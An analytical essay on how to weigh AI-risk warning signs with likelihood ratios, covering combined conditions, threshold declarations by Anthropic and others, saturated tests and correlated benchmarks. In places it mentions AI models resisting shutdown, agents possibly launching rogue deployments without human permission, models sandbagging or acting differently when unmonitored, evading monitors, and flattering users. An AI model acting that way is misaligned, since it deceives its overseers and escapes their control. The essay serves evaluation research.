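Turing found a way to check whether the likelihood ratios on a list are consistent with each other. If a hypothesis is false, the factor by which evidence multiplies its odds must average 1. In a safe project, each sign has a 20% chance of being present, which triples the odds of danger, and an 80% chance of being absent, which halves them, so the average is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1. If the list tripled the odds when a sign was present but left them unchanged when it was absent, the average would be 1.4, and each added sign would tend to raise the estimated odds of danger for a safe project.

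In this example, every sign is equally strong, so all projects with six hits have the same probability of danger, and a reader with the table could convert the count correctly. But which column to use depends on the base rate, so a score of 6/10 published without the base rate could mean 19%, 71% or 95%.

Very strong evidence can make up for a poor guess at the base rate. Turing imagines three messages that all have the same two letters in the 17th and 18th places, and asks whether the cipher has a rule that puts them there. The initial guess at the probability of such a rule is one in 5,000,000. But random letters would produce that pair in all three messages only one time in 676³, or about 309 million, so the final odds are about 60 to 1 in favour of the rule. If the initial guess were ten times too high, the odds would still be about 6 to 1. Six hits in the ten-indicator example have a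 combined ratio of only 46, so the same mistake there changes the answer from "probably" to "probably not".

Turing also warned that this calculation considers only two explanations, a permanent rule and pure chance, when there could be others nobody has thought of. For instance, the letters might be fixed for that day only. Checklists for AI have a similar problem. A model might resist shutdown because it is pursuing its own goals or because it misread an instruction to finish its task, and the likelihood ratio depends on how often each happens.

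### Unequal weights

The count loses information once some signs are stronger than others. Suppose each of ten signs has a likelihood ratio of 1.2. If all ten appear, they multiply the odds by 1.2¹⁰, or about 6, which raises a 5% probability to 25%. A single sign with a ratio of 20, about as strong as heavy smoking is for obstructive airway disease, raises the same 5% to 51%. But a checklist that gives every sign one point gives the ten weak signs ten times as many points as the strong one, when the strong sign should get about sixteen times as many as each weak one.

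Weak signs also appear often, even in safe projects. A sign with a ratio of 1.2 might appear in 60% of dangerous projects and 50% of safe ones. On a list of ten such signs, a typical safe project would score about 5/10 and a typical dangerous one about 6/10.

The weights for such signs are hard to set by judgement. I. J. Good thought that one deciban, a ratio of about 5/4, was close to the smallest weight of evidence a person can perceive. A ratio of 1.2 is smaller than that, so an expert who feels a sign is "slightly worrying" may not be able to tell whether its ratio is 1.2 or 1. If all ten ratios are really 1, a score of 10/10 leaves the probability at 5%.

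Equal weights have nonetheless ranked cases well in some fields where people can check the results. Even there, the total still has to be converted into a probability, and the ten-indicator table would be the wrong conversion.

### When several conditions must hold together

Some disasters require several conditions at once. Defence analysts have treated threat as capability times intent since at least the Cold War. Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces this rule to a 1958 paper on disarmament by J. David Singer, which multiplied estimated capability by estimated intent, so the perceived threat is zero if either is zero. Greenhough observes that the Soviet threat ended because the intent was lost, while the capability remained.

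Analyses of AI often add opportunity as a third condition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists three factors that a severe loss of control would require: capabilities that could undermine human control, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives the system the access to do so. For example, a system connected to cloud computing has chances to copy itself that a customer-service chatbot lacks.

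The invented figures below show a system at four stages. The first three columns give the probability that each condition holds, and for simplicity the conditions are independent.

| Stage | Capability | Intent | Opportunity | Average of the three | Probability if all three are needed | Probability if any one is enough |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 10% | 7% | 0.01% | 20% |
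| 2 | 50% | 1% | 50% | 34% | 0.25% | 75% |
| 3 | 90% | 1% | 90% | 60% | 0.8% | 99% |
| 4 | 90% | 40% | 90% | 73% | 32% | 99% |

If all three conditions are needed, the average climbs from 7% to 60% while the probability of disaster stays below 1%. Between stages 3 and 4, the average rises by only 13 points while the probability becomes forty times higher. Someone watching the average would therefore see most of the increase before the danger was substantial. If any one condition is enough, the average is too low at every stage.

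METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* applies the same reasoning to real systems. METR, an independent evaluator, used means, motive and opportunity to assess whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against the companies' countermeasures. A checklist could score the robust version 2/3, although METR judged that the agents could not achieve it at the time. METR expected plausible rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

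Careful weighting doesn't fully solve the problem, because conditional independence fails when danger requires several conditions together. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 projects have the capability, 500 have the opportunity and 100 have the intent, all independently, and that inspectors can see each condition perfectly. The 25 projects with all three are the dangerous ones. Capability and opportunity each have a likelihood ratio of about 2, and intent has a ratio of 13. Combining these ratios with the starting odds of 25 to 975 gives a project with all three conditions a 58% chance of being dangerous, but the true figure is 100%. The error arises because the conditions are not independent among the 975 safe projects, where any project with both capability and opportunity must lack intent.

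A score can correct for this by giving extra points for combinations of observations. Peot (2013), in *Geometric Implications of the Naive Bayes Assumption*, shows that a weighted sum is exact when yes-or-no observations are independent, and that dependence between them adds terms that multiply observations together. One such term might award points only when intent and capability are both present.

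Peot also gives a case that no weighted sum of separate observations can handle, in which the right decision depends on whether exactly one of two observations is true. AI tests could produce such a case. Suppose evaluators run the same test of hacking ability twice, once openly and once in disguise, and suspect a model of adjusting its performance if it passes one and fails the other. No choice of fixed points for passing each test can give both kinds of suspicious model a higher total than the models that pass both and the models that fail both.

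Huang and colleagues calculate their loss-of-control score by rating a model's misaligned motives, its harmful capabilities and its ability to evade monitoring, then multiplying the three ratings, reasoning that risk is high only when all three coincide. Their simulations partly share this assumption, since a case counts as a failure only if the model both completes the harmful task and escapes the monitor. The strong correlation between scores and failures therefore supports multiplication for that kind of failure, but it can't show that every real loss of control would work the same way.

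A product of ratings is not automatically a probability either. The models in the study scored between 0.06 and 0.17, but moderate ratings can produce scores that low, since a model rated 0.55 on all three factors would score 0.17. The factors may also rise together. When Huang and colleagues compared versions of Alibaba's Qwen models with and without extended reasoning, the reasoning versions had misaligned-motive ratings 18% to 33% higher and were generally more capable. If two conditions each have a 10% probability and always occur together, both hold 10% of the time, but multiplying their probabilities as if they were independent gives 1%, which understates the risk tenfold. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their formula leaves open the finer interactions between the factors.

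Whichever formula an index uses, its inputs need meaningful scales. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines the gap between what AI can do and what its controllers can handle as capability minus control. It cautions that putting two unrelated indices on a scale from 0 to 1 does not make them comparable, and uses the subtraction only to express the idea. A product is less sensitive to this problem than a sum, because doubling the scale of one factor doubles every system's score and leaves the ranking unchanged. But a zero in a product must mean that the factor is absent. If a rating of zero for intent only means that testers found none, it shouldn't reduce the whole score to zero.

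The necessary conditions also vary with the type of disaster. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a sudden loss of control in which a single AI system competently carries out plans that end in catastrophe, whether or not it intends the result. An index that multiplied by intent would miss this disaster if the system had no harmful aim. A better calculation would multiply the conditions within each route to disaster, then find the chance that at least one route leads there. If two independent routes have probabilities of 0.8% and 5%, that chance is about 5.8%.

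An any-one rule, like the one behind the leading companies' thresholds, can miss several moderate capabilities that are dangerous together. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that thresholds for individual capabilities do not usually assess the risk from combinations of capabilities at different levels. A model could stay just below the limits for hacking, persuasion and autonomous work and still be able to talk an employee into granting access, exploit it and continue unsupervised. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that capabilities may interact in ways researchers do not yet understand well, which makes it hard to tell when a model has crossed a threshold.

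## How a measurement becomes a crossed threshold

A checklist records whether an AI model has a dangerous ability, but evaluators only observe how the model did on some tasks. Someone then has to decide whether the result counts as a hit. Automated AI research is a useful example. Anthropic set its first threshold for this ability in October 2024 and declared in November 2026 that it had met a later version of the threshold.

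### From test results to a verdict

Evaluators give a model research tasks, such as making a piece of training code run faster, and record how many it completes. The result depends on how hard they try to draw out the model's full ability, which they call *elicitation*. Suppose a model completes a task in 20% of its attempts. An evaluator who allows one attempt will see a success 20% of the time, and one who allows ten attempts and keeps the best will see a success 89% of the time. Letting a model reason step by step before it answers can also raise its score. Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques of these two kinds, though it thought the risk of badly underestimating its models was low. (Some models also behave differently when they are being tested, which is a separate problem.)

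The evaluators then compare the score with a cut-off. A cautious developer sets the cut-off low, so that a model reaches it before becoming dangerous. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer between the models it tested and the dangerous level. The company dropped the number in October 2024 because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. A model that reaches such a cut-off might therefore be close to the dangerous level or far from it.

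Test scores rarely show conclusively whether a model has crossed a threshold, so experts have to judge. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, which was the threshold at the time. But it warned that ruling out this ability was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". A Risk Report later that month argued that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, partly on the basis of a survey of Anthropic's own staff.

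METR (2026) reviewed that argument and found the evidence inadequate. The survey had too few respondents, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because of evidence that arrived after the model's release, including METR's own tests. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, such as Anthropic's internal tests and its monitoring for signs of acceleration.

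A staff survey also measures how much faster employees feel they work, while Anthropic's current threshold concerns how fast AI improves. Doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double that rate. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says there is extremely limited evidence on how much Mythos, a later Anthropic model, sped up AI research, and asks Anthropic to clarify how its survey figures relate to overall progress.

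Finally, the company's leaders decide what to declare, and they have their own interests. According to GovAI, one of Anthropic's arguments for rewriting its policy in 2026 was that the old rules gave it an incentive not to declare a high threshold crossed, because doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. Under rules like those, a declaration is strong evidence that the threshold was crossed, since the company is acting against its own interest, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that the model is safe.

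### What a cut-off throws away

Recording a score only as a hit or an absence discards how far it was from the cut-off. Suppose 5% of models have a dangerous ability. They average 60 points on a test, and the other models average 40. Scores in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, so about two-thirds of models score within 10 points of their group's average. The cut-off is 50.

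| Score | Entry on the checklist | Likelihood ratio of the score | Probability of the ability, given the score | Probability, given only the entry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 35 | Absence | 0.05 | 0.3% | 1% |
| 49 | Absence | 0.8 | 4% | 1% |
| 51 | Hit | 1.2 | 6% | 22% |
| 75 | Hit | 148 | 89% | 22% |

Scores of 49 and 51 are nearly the same evidence, and neither moves the probability that a model has the ability far from 5%. Yet the checklist gives a point for 51 and none for 49. It gives the same point for 75, though a model that scores 75 is about fifteen times as likely to have the ability as one that scores 51.

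Chance affects which side of the cut-off a model lands on. If a model can do 45% of all tasks of a certain kind, and the cut-off is 50 tasks out of 100 drawn at random, the model has an 18% chance of reaching it. If a developer tests four equally able versions and counts the threshold as crossed if any of them reaches it, the chance rises to 55%. Frequent testing can therefore add points to a tally even if the models' abilities don't change.

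A checklist with a threshold of 2 scores a measurement of 1.97 the same as 1.0. Anthropic's report on its own rate of progress in August 2026 shows how much such a cut-off can hide. In the public version, the company reported that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2", which was its threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version that METR read. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

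### Ability is not the same as harm

Even a perfect measurement of a model's ability does not show how much risk the model poses. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. They also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because a threshold meant to give early warning should be crossed while the risk is still low.

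Safeguards widen the gap between a model's capability score and the harm it enables. Suppose 1,000 people try to use an AI model to make a weapon. Model A is above the capability threshold and would give effective help to 50 of them, but its filters block 98% of those attempts, so it helps one person. Model B is just below the threshold, has no filters, and helps five. A scores one point on a capability checklist and B scores none, although B helps five times as many people make a weapon.

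Crossing a threshold can even reduce the risk if it makes a company add safeguards it would otherwise have left out. But safeguards can fail, because users find ways around filters and a thief who steals a model's weights can run the model without the safeguards. So the size of the gap between ability and harm is also uncertain, and a point for capability gives no information about it.

### Crossings declared as a precaution

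Developers sometimes act as if a model has crossed a threshold because they can't show that it hasn't. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The company said it had not determined whether the model had crossed the relevant threshold, which concerned helping people with basic technical training make weapons capable of mass casualties. It had ruled this out for every earlier model but could not clearly do so for Claude Opus 4.

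Two months later, OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI treated it as its first system with High capability in biology and chemistry. It defined High as the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In the document published with the release, OpenAI stated that it had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, but it chose to apply the safeguards anyway.

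Google DeepMind has a separate alert that is supposed to go off before a model reaches a critical capability level. Gemini 2.5 Pro set off the alert for hacking in 2025. The company judged that the model had not reached the critical level but that a version released in the next few months might reach it. It therefore sped up its work on safeguards.

A checklist could give one point for each of these events, and one more for a confirmed crossing. But "we can't rule it out", "it isn't there yet but may be soon" and "we have established it" are very different evidence. Suppose, for example, that 100 of 2,000 models have a dangerous ability. One developer flags a model only when tests give positive evidence of the ability, which happens for 90% of capable models and 10% of incapable ones. Another flags a model whenever there is doubt, which happens for 95% of capable models and 60% of incapable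 ones.

| | Flag requires evidence | Doubt is enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capable models flagged, out of 100 | 90 | 95 |
| Incapable models flagged, out of 1,900 | 190 | 1,140 |
| Likelihood ratio of a flag | 9 | 1.6 |
| Chance that a flagged model is capable | 32% | 8% |
| Chance that an unflagged model is capable | 0.6% | 0.7% |

The cautious rule may still be the better policy. It catches five more capable models but raises 950 more false alarms, so it is worth using if missing a capable model is more than 190 times as bad as adding safeguards to a model that doesn't need them. That is easy to believe for a weapon that could start a pandemic. But a flag raised out of doubt increases the probability that the model is capable only from 5% to 8%. In a score that adds logarithms of likelihood ratios, it should get about a fifth of the points of a flag based on evidence.

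A checklist can also count evidence at the wrong time. When OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a checklist would probably have added a point. Most of the evidence came with the September finding that Astra met the threshold, but the checklist would not have added anything for it because the point would already have been counted.

### Tests that every model passes

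A test is *saturated* when models do so well on it that it can no longer be used to tell them apart. In explaining its new policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly and easily, so it can't make a strong argument that the risk is low. It also doesn't think that passing these tests is a strong argument that the risk is high, and it calls the region between the two a "zone of ambiguity".

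Passing a test becomes weaker evidence of capability as more incapable models pass it. Suppose that at first 90% of models capable of helping someone make a weapon pass a biology test, and 10% of incapable models do. A pass then has a likelihood ratio of 9. A few years later, incapable models have also learned the textbook answers, so 90% of them pass, along with 99% of capable ones, and the ratio falls to 1.1. On a checklist of ten such tests, a typical incapable model would now score 9/10. A failure would still be reassuring, since it is ten times as common among incapable models, but few models fail.

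Harder tests can help, but they are slow. Anthropic supported an extensive trial in a real laboratory, which should resemble the real threat more closely than a written test does. The results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

Tests of AI research ability have the same problem. A forum post, *wunan's shortform*, discusses an Anthropic system card (a document describing a model's abilities and safety tests) that reported all of the company's tests of AI research ability were close to saturation. The card also said that heavy users of the model reported a median speed-up of 2 times in their own work and a mean above 3. The post suggests that these numbers are inflated, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. But when the tests are saturated, a company has little to rely on besides its staff's impressions.

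### Why Anthropic rewrote its policy

Ambiguous thresholds were one of Anthropic's main reasons for replacing its policy in February 2026. The company had hoped that a crossed threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act, but models approached the thresholds without clearly passing them. Anthropic could add safeguards to its own models as a precaution, but uncertainty about whether a model had crossed a threshold was a weak argument for asking others to do the same.

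It gave two other reasons. The first was that government action on AI safety had been slow and the political climate had turned against regulation. The second was that some safeguards the old policy would have required for more capable models looked impossible for one company to achieve. For example, the research organisation RAND describes its highest standard for protecting a model's weights, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

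Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) removes the company's earlier promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. That promise implied that Anthropic would pause if they didn't. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it moves the most demanding safeguards into the recommendations. Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also stopped writing fixed lists of safeguards for future levels of capability. Instead, it recommends that developers across the industry make a "strong argument" that catastrophe is unlikely.

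In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic will decide for itself whether its argument is strong. He argues that the old safety levels were valuable to outsiders because Anthropic had to do what it had promised or admit that it hadn't. A company that only needs to convince itself can always do so if the stakes are high enough. He also points out that nothing in the new policy automatically stops a release.

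Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account by the person who led the rewrite, replies that Anthropic could always revise its commitments and had warned that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar ones. He concedes that it was easy to think the commitments were binding. GovAI's reviewers were negative about the new policy at first but became more positive on closer reading, particularly because the Risk Reports and a new public list of safety goals make the company more transparent. Losing the old promise worried them less than it worried others, partly because the promise had an escape clause and they already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They still think dropping it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks.

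The critics are right that the commitments about future models are weaker. The protections already in place did not change, and the new Risk Reports give outsiders more to examine than a list of crossed thresholds did. But crossing a threshold now has less definite consequences, so readers who learn that Anthropic has crossed one can infer less about what the company will do next.

### Thresholds that change between versions

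The new policy also changed what counts as a crossing. Anthropic has now defined its threshold for automated AI research in five ways.

| Date | What would count |
| --- | --- |
| October 2024 | AI that can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Two thresholds: fully automating entry-level AI research work, and dramatically accelerating AI progress |
| February 2026 | One threshold: a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
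| April 2026 | The same, but clarified to mean doubling the rate of AI progress and not the productivity of researchers |
| July 2026 | AI progress must actually be speeding up, and not merely be faster than it would be without AI |

A model that could replace an entry-level researcher but speed up progress by only 30% would have crossed a threshold in 2025, but since February 2026 it would cross none. The July change matters if other sources of progress shrink. Suppose a chip shortage halved the rate of progress and AI then doubled it, bringing it back to normal. AI would be contributing as much as in a true doubling, but the threshold would not be met. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and "has proven difficult to operationalize".

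In May, Anthropic made its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons easier to reach in one way and harder in another. The February version required potential damage "far beyond" that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19, while the May version requires only damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse. But the model must now be able to replace a rare expert, whereas before it only had to help significantly.

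Version 3.0 also added a whole category, sabotage by AI systems, and removed another, radiological and nuclear weapons. GovAI notes that Anthropic gave no reason for the removal and guesses that the company now considers these risks unlikely to be catastrophic.

These changes make a plot of the totals over time hard to interpret. If a score rises from 1/4 to 2/4 between two versions, models may have become more dangerous, or the company may have lowered a threshold or replaced an item. Someone would have to rescore the older models under the newer definitions to tell which.

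### A threshold met by expectation

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and American law required it to describe its risks in a filing called an S-1. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of one paragraph from that filing. On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its research until afterwards. On November 2, it added that this had already happened. On November 10, it announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", and said that the decision did not rest on what it had observed from current models.

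The policy allows this because the threshold is met if Anthropic observes *or expects* a doubling. The rule makes sense because most measures of progress lag behind the research. By the time a new model's scores reveal a faster trend, the research that produced it is over, so a company that waited for the scores would start preparing too late.

But declaring a threshold crossed because of what is expected is a forecast, and a checklist would record it in the same way as an observation. One day before the announcement, Anthropic published a system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which it judged had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements don't conflict, since the system card is about a single model and the announcement is about where the company's research is heading. Still, a tally updated on both November 9 and November 10 would have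 gained a point without any new model or test result.

Outsiders did have some independent evidence. METR had spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. It concluded on November 5, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

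The estimate of "about twice as fast" has wide error bars. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's main benchmark measure gave 1.9 times the rate between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or near 3.

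The threshold also requires that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. METR tentatively guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and that it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year. Lorica cautions that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier real-world work.

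METR's assessment makes Anthropic's declaration more believable but can't confirm it. Most of the METR and Anthropic researchers involved leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by July 15. METR's later estimate is centred almost exactly on the cut-off, so a small error could change the result. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including forecasts for future models, because it could help other developers go faster. Anthropic's filing does not specify which future models it is referring to, how much acceleration the company expects from them, or when. Without those details, outsiders can't work out how likely Anthropic would have been to make the same announcement if no doubling were coming, so they can't give the announcement a likelihood ratio.

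## Correlated indicators and double counting

In November 2026, someone keeping a checklist could have found many signs that AI was speeding up its own development. METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, journalists and bloggers had written about the estimate, and models were scoring higher on tests of programming, mathematics and hacking. The articles repeated METR's estimate, so they added no evidence. The test scores were separate measurements, but a single cause, more capable models, may have raised them all.

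Adding a point for each article would be double counting, which deleting the extra entries would fix. Adding a point for each test would give the tests too much weight, because it treats them as independent. Deleting the extra tests would go too far, though, since each may still add a little information.

### When one cause drives every indicator

Suppose again that 50 of 1,000 AI projects are dangerous. General capability, meaning a model's all-round skill, is high in 90% of the dangerous projects and 40% of the safe ones. A list has ten indicators that respond only to general capability. Each appears with probability 0.8 if capability is high and 0.1 if it is low.

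Each indicator looks moderately useful on its own. It appears in 73% of dangerous projects (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1) and 38% of safe ones (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1), so a hit has a likelihood ratio of 1.92. Someone who assumed the indicators were independent would multiply ten of these ratios, get about 680, and conclude that a project with ten hits has a 97% chance of being dangerous.

The true probability is about 11%. Ten hits show only that a project's general capability is high. Of the 1,000 projects, 45 dangerous ones and 380 safe ones have high capability, so 45 of the 425 high-capability projects are dangerous. Even a thousand such indicators could not raise the probability above 11%, because someone who knew for certain that capability was high would still arrive at that figure.

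| Hits out of ten | Probability of danger if the indicators were independent | Actual probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.001% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 3% |
| 5 | 2% | 10% |
| 6 | 9% | 11% |
| 8 | 65% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 11% |

The actual probability rises between three and five hits, where the count is enough to tell whether capability is high, and then stops rising. Assuming independence overestimates the probability at seven or more hits and underestimates it below that. With no hits, the assumption makes a project look almost certainly safe, even though 5 of the 575 projects with low capability are dangerous and these indicators can't detect them.

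Raising the probability above 11% requires an indicator that separates dangerous projects from safe ones among highly capable projects. Such an indicator might test what a model tries to do when its input suggests that it is unmonitored. If the indicator had a likelihood ratio of 10 among these projects, a single hit would raise the probability from 11% to 54%, whereas the ten original indicators together raised it only from 5% to 11%.

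### How many independent indicators a list is worth

For indicators measured on a scale, such as test scores, a short formula gives the size of the problem. Suppose a list has n scores that all follow bell curves with the same spread, that dangerous projects average higher than safe ones by the same amount on each, and that every pair of scores has the same correlation r. The list is then worth as much as this number of independent scores:

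effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

The formula comes from how much averaging reduces noise. If each score has a variance of 1, the average of m independent scores has a variance of 1/m. The errors of correlated scores partly move together, so the average of n of them has a variance of (1 + (n − 1) × r)/n. Setting the two variances equal and solving for m gives the effective number of independent scores.

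| Correlation | Ten indicators are worth | Fifty indicators are worth | Most that any number can be worth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 50 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.96 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

At a correlation of 0.5, ten indicators provide as much information as 1.8 independent ones, and fifty provide as much as just under 2. If each of the ten scores would double the odds of danger on its own, ten independent scores would together multiply the odds by 1,024 and raise a 5% probability to 98%. At a correlation of 0.5, they would multiply the odds by only about 3.5 and raise the probability to 16%.

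The formula is only a rough guide for indicators that are either present or absent. In the common-cause example, the correlation between any two indicators is about 0.5 among safe projects and 0.2 among dangerous ones, and ten hits provide about as much evidence as 1.2 independent hits.

Double counting depends on the correlation between indicators *within* each hypothesis, meaning among the safe projects and among the dangerous ones taken separately. This can be very different from the correlation across all projects. Suppose half of a group of projects are dangerous, and two signs each appear in 95% of the dangerous projects and 5% of the safe ones, independently within each half. Across the whole group, the two signs have a correlation of 0.81, but only because danger causes both of them, which is what makes them good indicators. Each sign present multiplies the odds of danger by 19, and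 both together multiply them by 361. Discounting the second sign because of the 0.81 correlation would discard good evidence.

Nobody can measure these correlations directly without a record of AI disasters. The closest data are the scores of many models on many tests. None of those models is known to have caused a catastrophe, so we can use their scores to roughly estimate the correlation among safe systems, but not among dangerous ones.

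### AI test scores tend to rise together

Researchers analyze these scores with factor analysis or a related method, principal component analysis, to look for a single underlying quantity that accounts for as much of the variance between models as possible. This quantity, called the first factor, would account for nearly all of the variance if models that did well on one test did well on every other, and for about a tenth if there were ten unrelated tests.

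*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 96 versions of AI models on twelve benchmarks, or standard tests, covering academic knowledge, scientific programming, long documents and several kinds of professional work. Scores on every pair of benchmarks were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79, and the first component accounted for 79% of the variance. If the same correlation held within each hypothesis, the twelve benchmarks would provide about as much evidence as 1.2 independent ones.

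Other recent estimates run from about half to three-quarters. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds that one factor accounts for 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks, and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) puts the figure at almost 70%. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component captures about half. (The figures of 79% and 75% are not independent of each other, since both studies took their scores from the same company, Artificial Analysis.)

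Choosing tests from different subjects reduces double counting less than one might expect. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, compared 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 across categories. A checklist that covers biology, hacking and AI research may therefore be less varied than it looks.

Part of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* points out that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which pushes correlations up. Zhu tried to remove this effect by adjusting every score for the model's release date. The main factor's share of the tests' shared variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the sample was too small to rule out no change. Zhu also cites work by Kearns in which adjusting for model size instead lowered the average correlation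 from 0.64 to 0.48. Ten tests would be worth about 1.5 independent ones at a correlation of 0.64 and 1.9 at 0.48.

The common factor may also be weakening. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that the first component of four benchmarks accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among models released from September 2024 on. Krakauer suggests that models have begun to specialise, some in long chains of reasoning and others in breadth of knowledge, but the later group had only four models, too few to establish a trend.

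A list kept over several years has the same problem as a study that mixes old and new models. As models improve, they reach milestones in many fields at about the same time, and the total climbs quickly. The improvement is real and may well be dangerous, but the total counts what is mostly one development more than once.

### Do safety tests measure anything separate?

A list of warning signs usually includes behaviour as well as skill. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked in *Safetywashing* how far safety benchmarks merely track general capability. They combined twelve capability benchmarks into a single score, which captured 70.8% of the variance among chat models, and compared it with the models' results on safety benchmarks. About half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capability.

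The link was especially strong for dangerous knowledge. Ren and colleagues scored their tests so that a higher number meant a safer model, and the correlations with capability were −87.5% for biology, −81.1% for chemistry and −86.0% for hacking. More capable models therefore tended to know more that could help an attacker. A checklist with one entry for each subject could gain three points from the release of one more capable model.

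Tests of what models tend to do were less closely correlated with capability than tests of what they know. In the same study, more capable models were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear (a correlation of −66.8%). Resistance to three kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) had weaker correlations with capability, from −28% to −43%. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured how readily models turn to dangerous methods and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between capability and safety.

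Results from different safety tests can also be weakly correlated. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran 18 models on three benchmarks for AI agents. One tests whether a model can recognise unsafe behaviour in records of past tasks, another whether it resists instructions planted by an attacker, and the third whether it carries out harmful tasks. The median correlation between benchmarks was 0.22. For example, Llama 3.1 8B was the safest of the 18 on harmful tasks but the worst at recognising harmless records, identifying only 4% of them correctly. Ten indicators with a correlation of 0.22 would be equivalent to 3.4 independent ones, nearly twice as many as at a correlation of 0.5.

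In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) analysed eight safety benchmarks and found that one factor explained 47% of the variance and three explained 77%. The benchmarks therefore overlap, but they don't all measure the same thing. They interpret the three factors as how strictly a model refuses requests, how truthful it is, and how it handles requests that are harmful only in context. Two of the refusal benchmarks, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, had a correlation of 0.89, so together they count as about 1.06 independent tests. A checklist could reasonably give those two benchmarks one point between them and give truthfulness a separate point, because it was almost unrelated to refusal.

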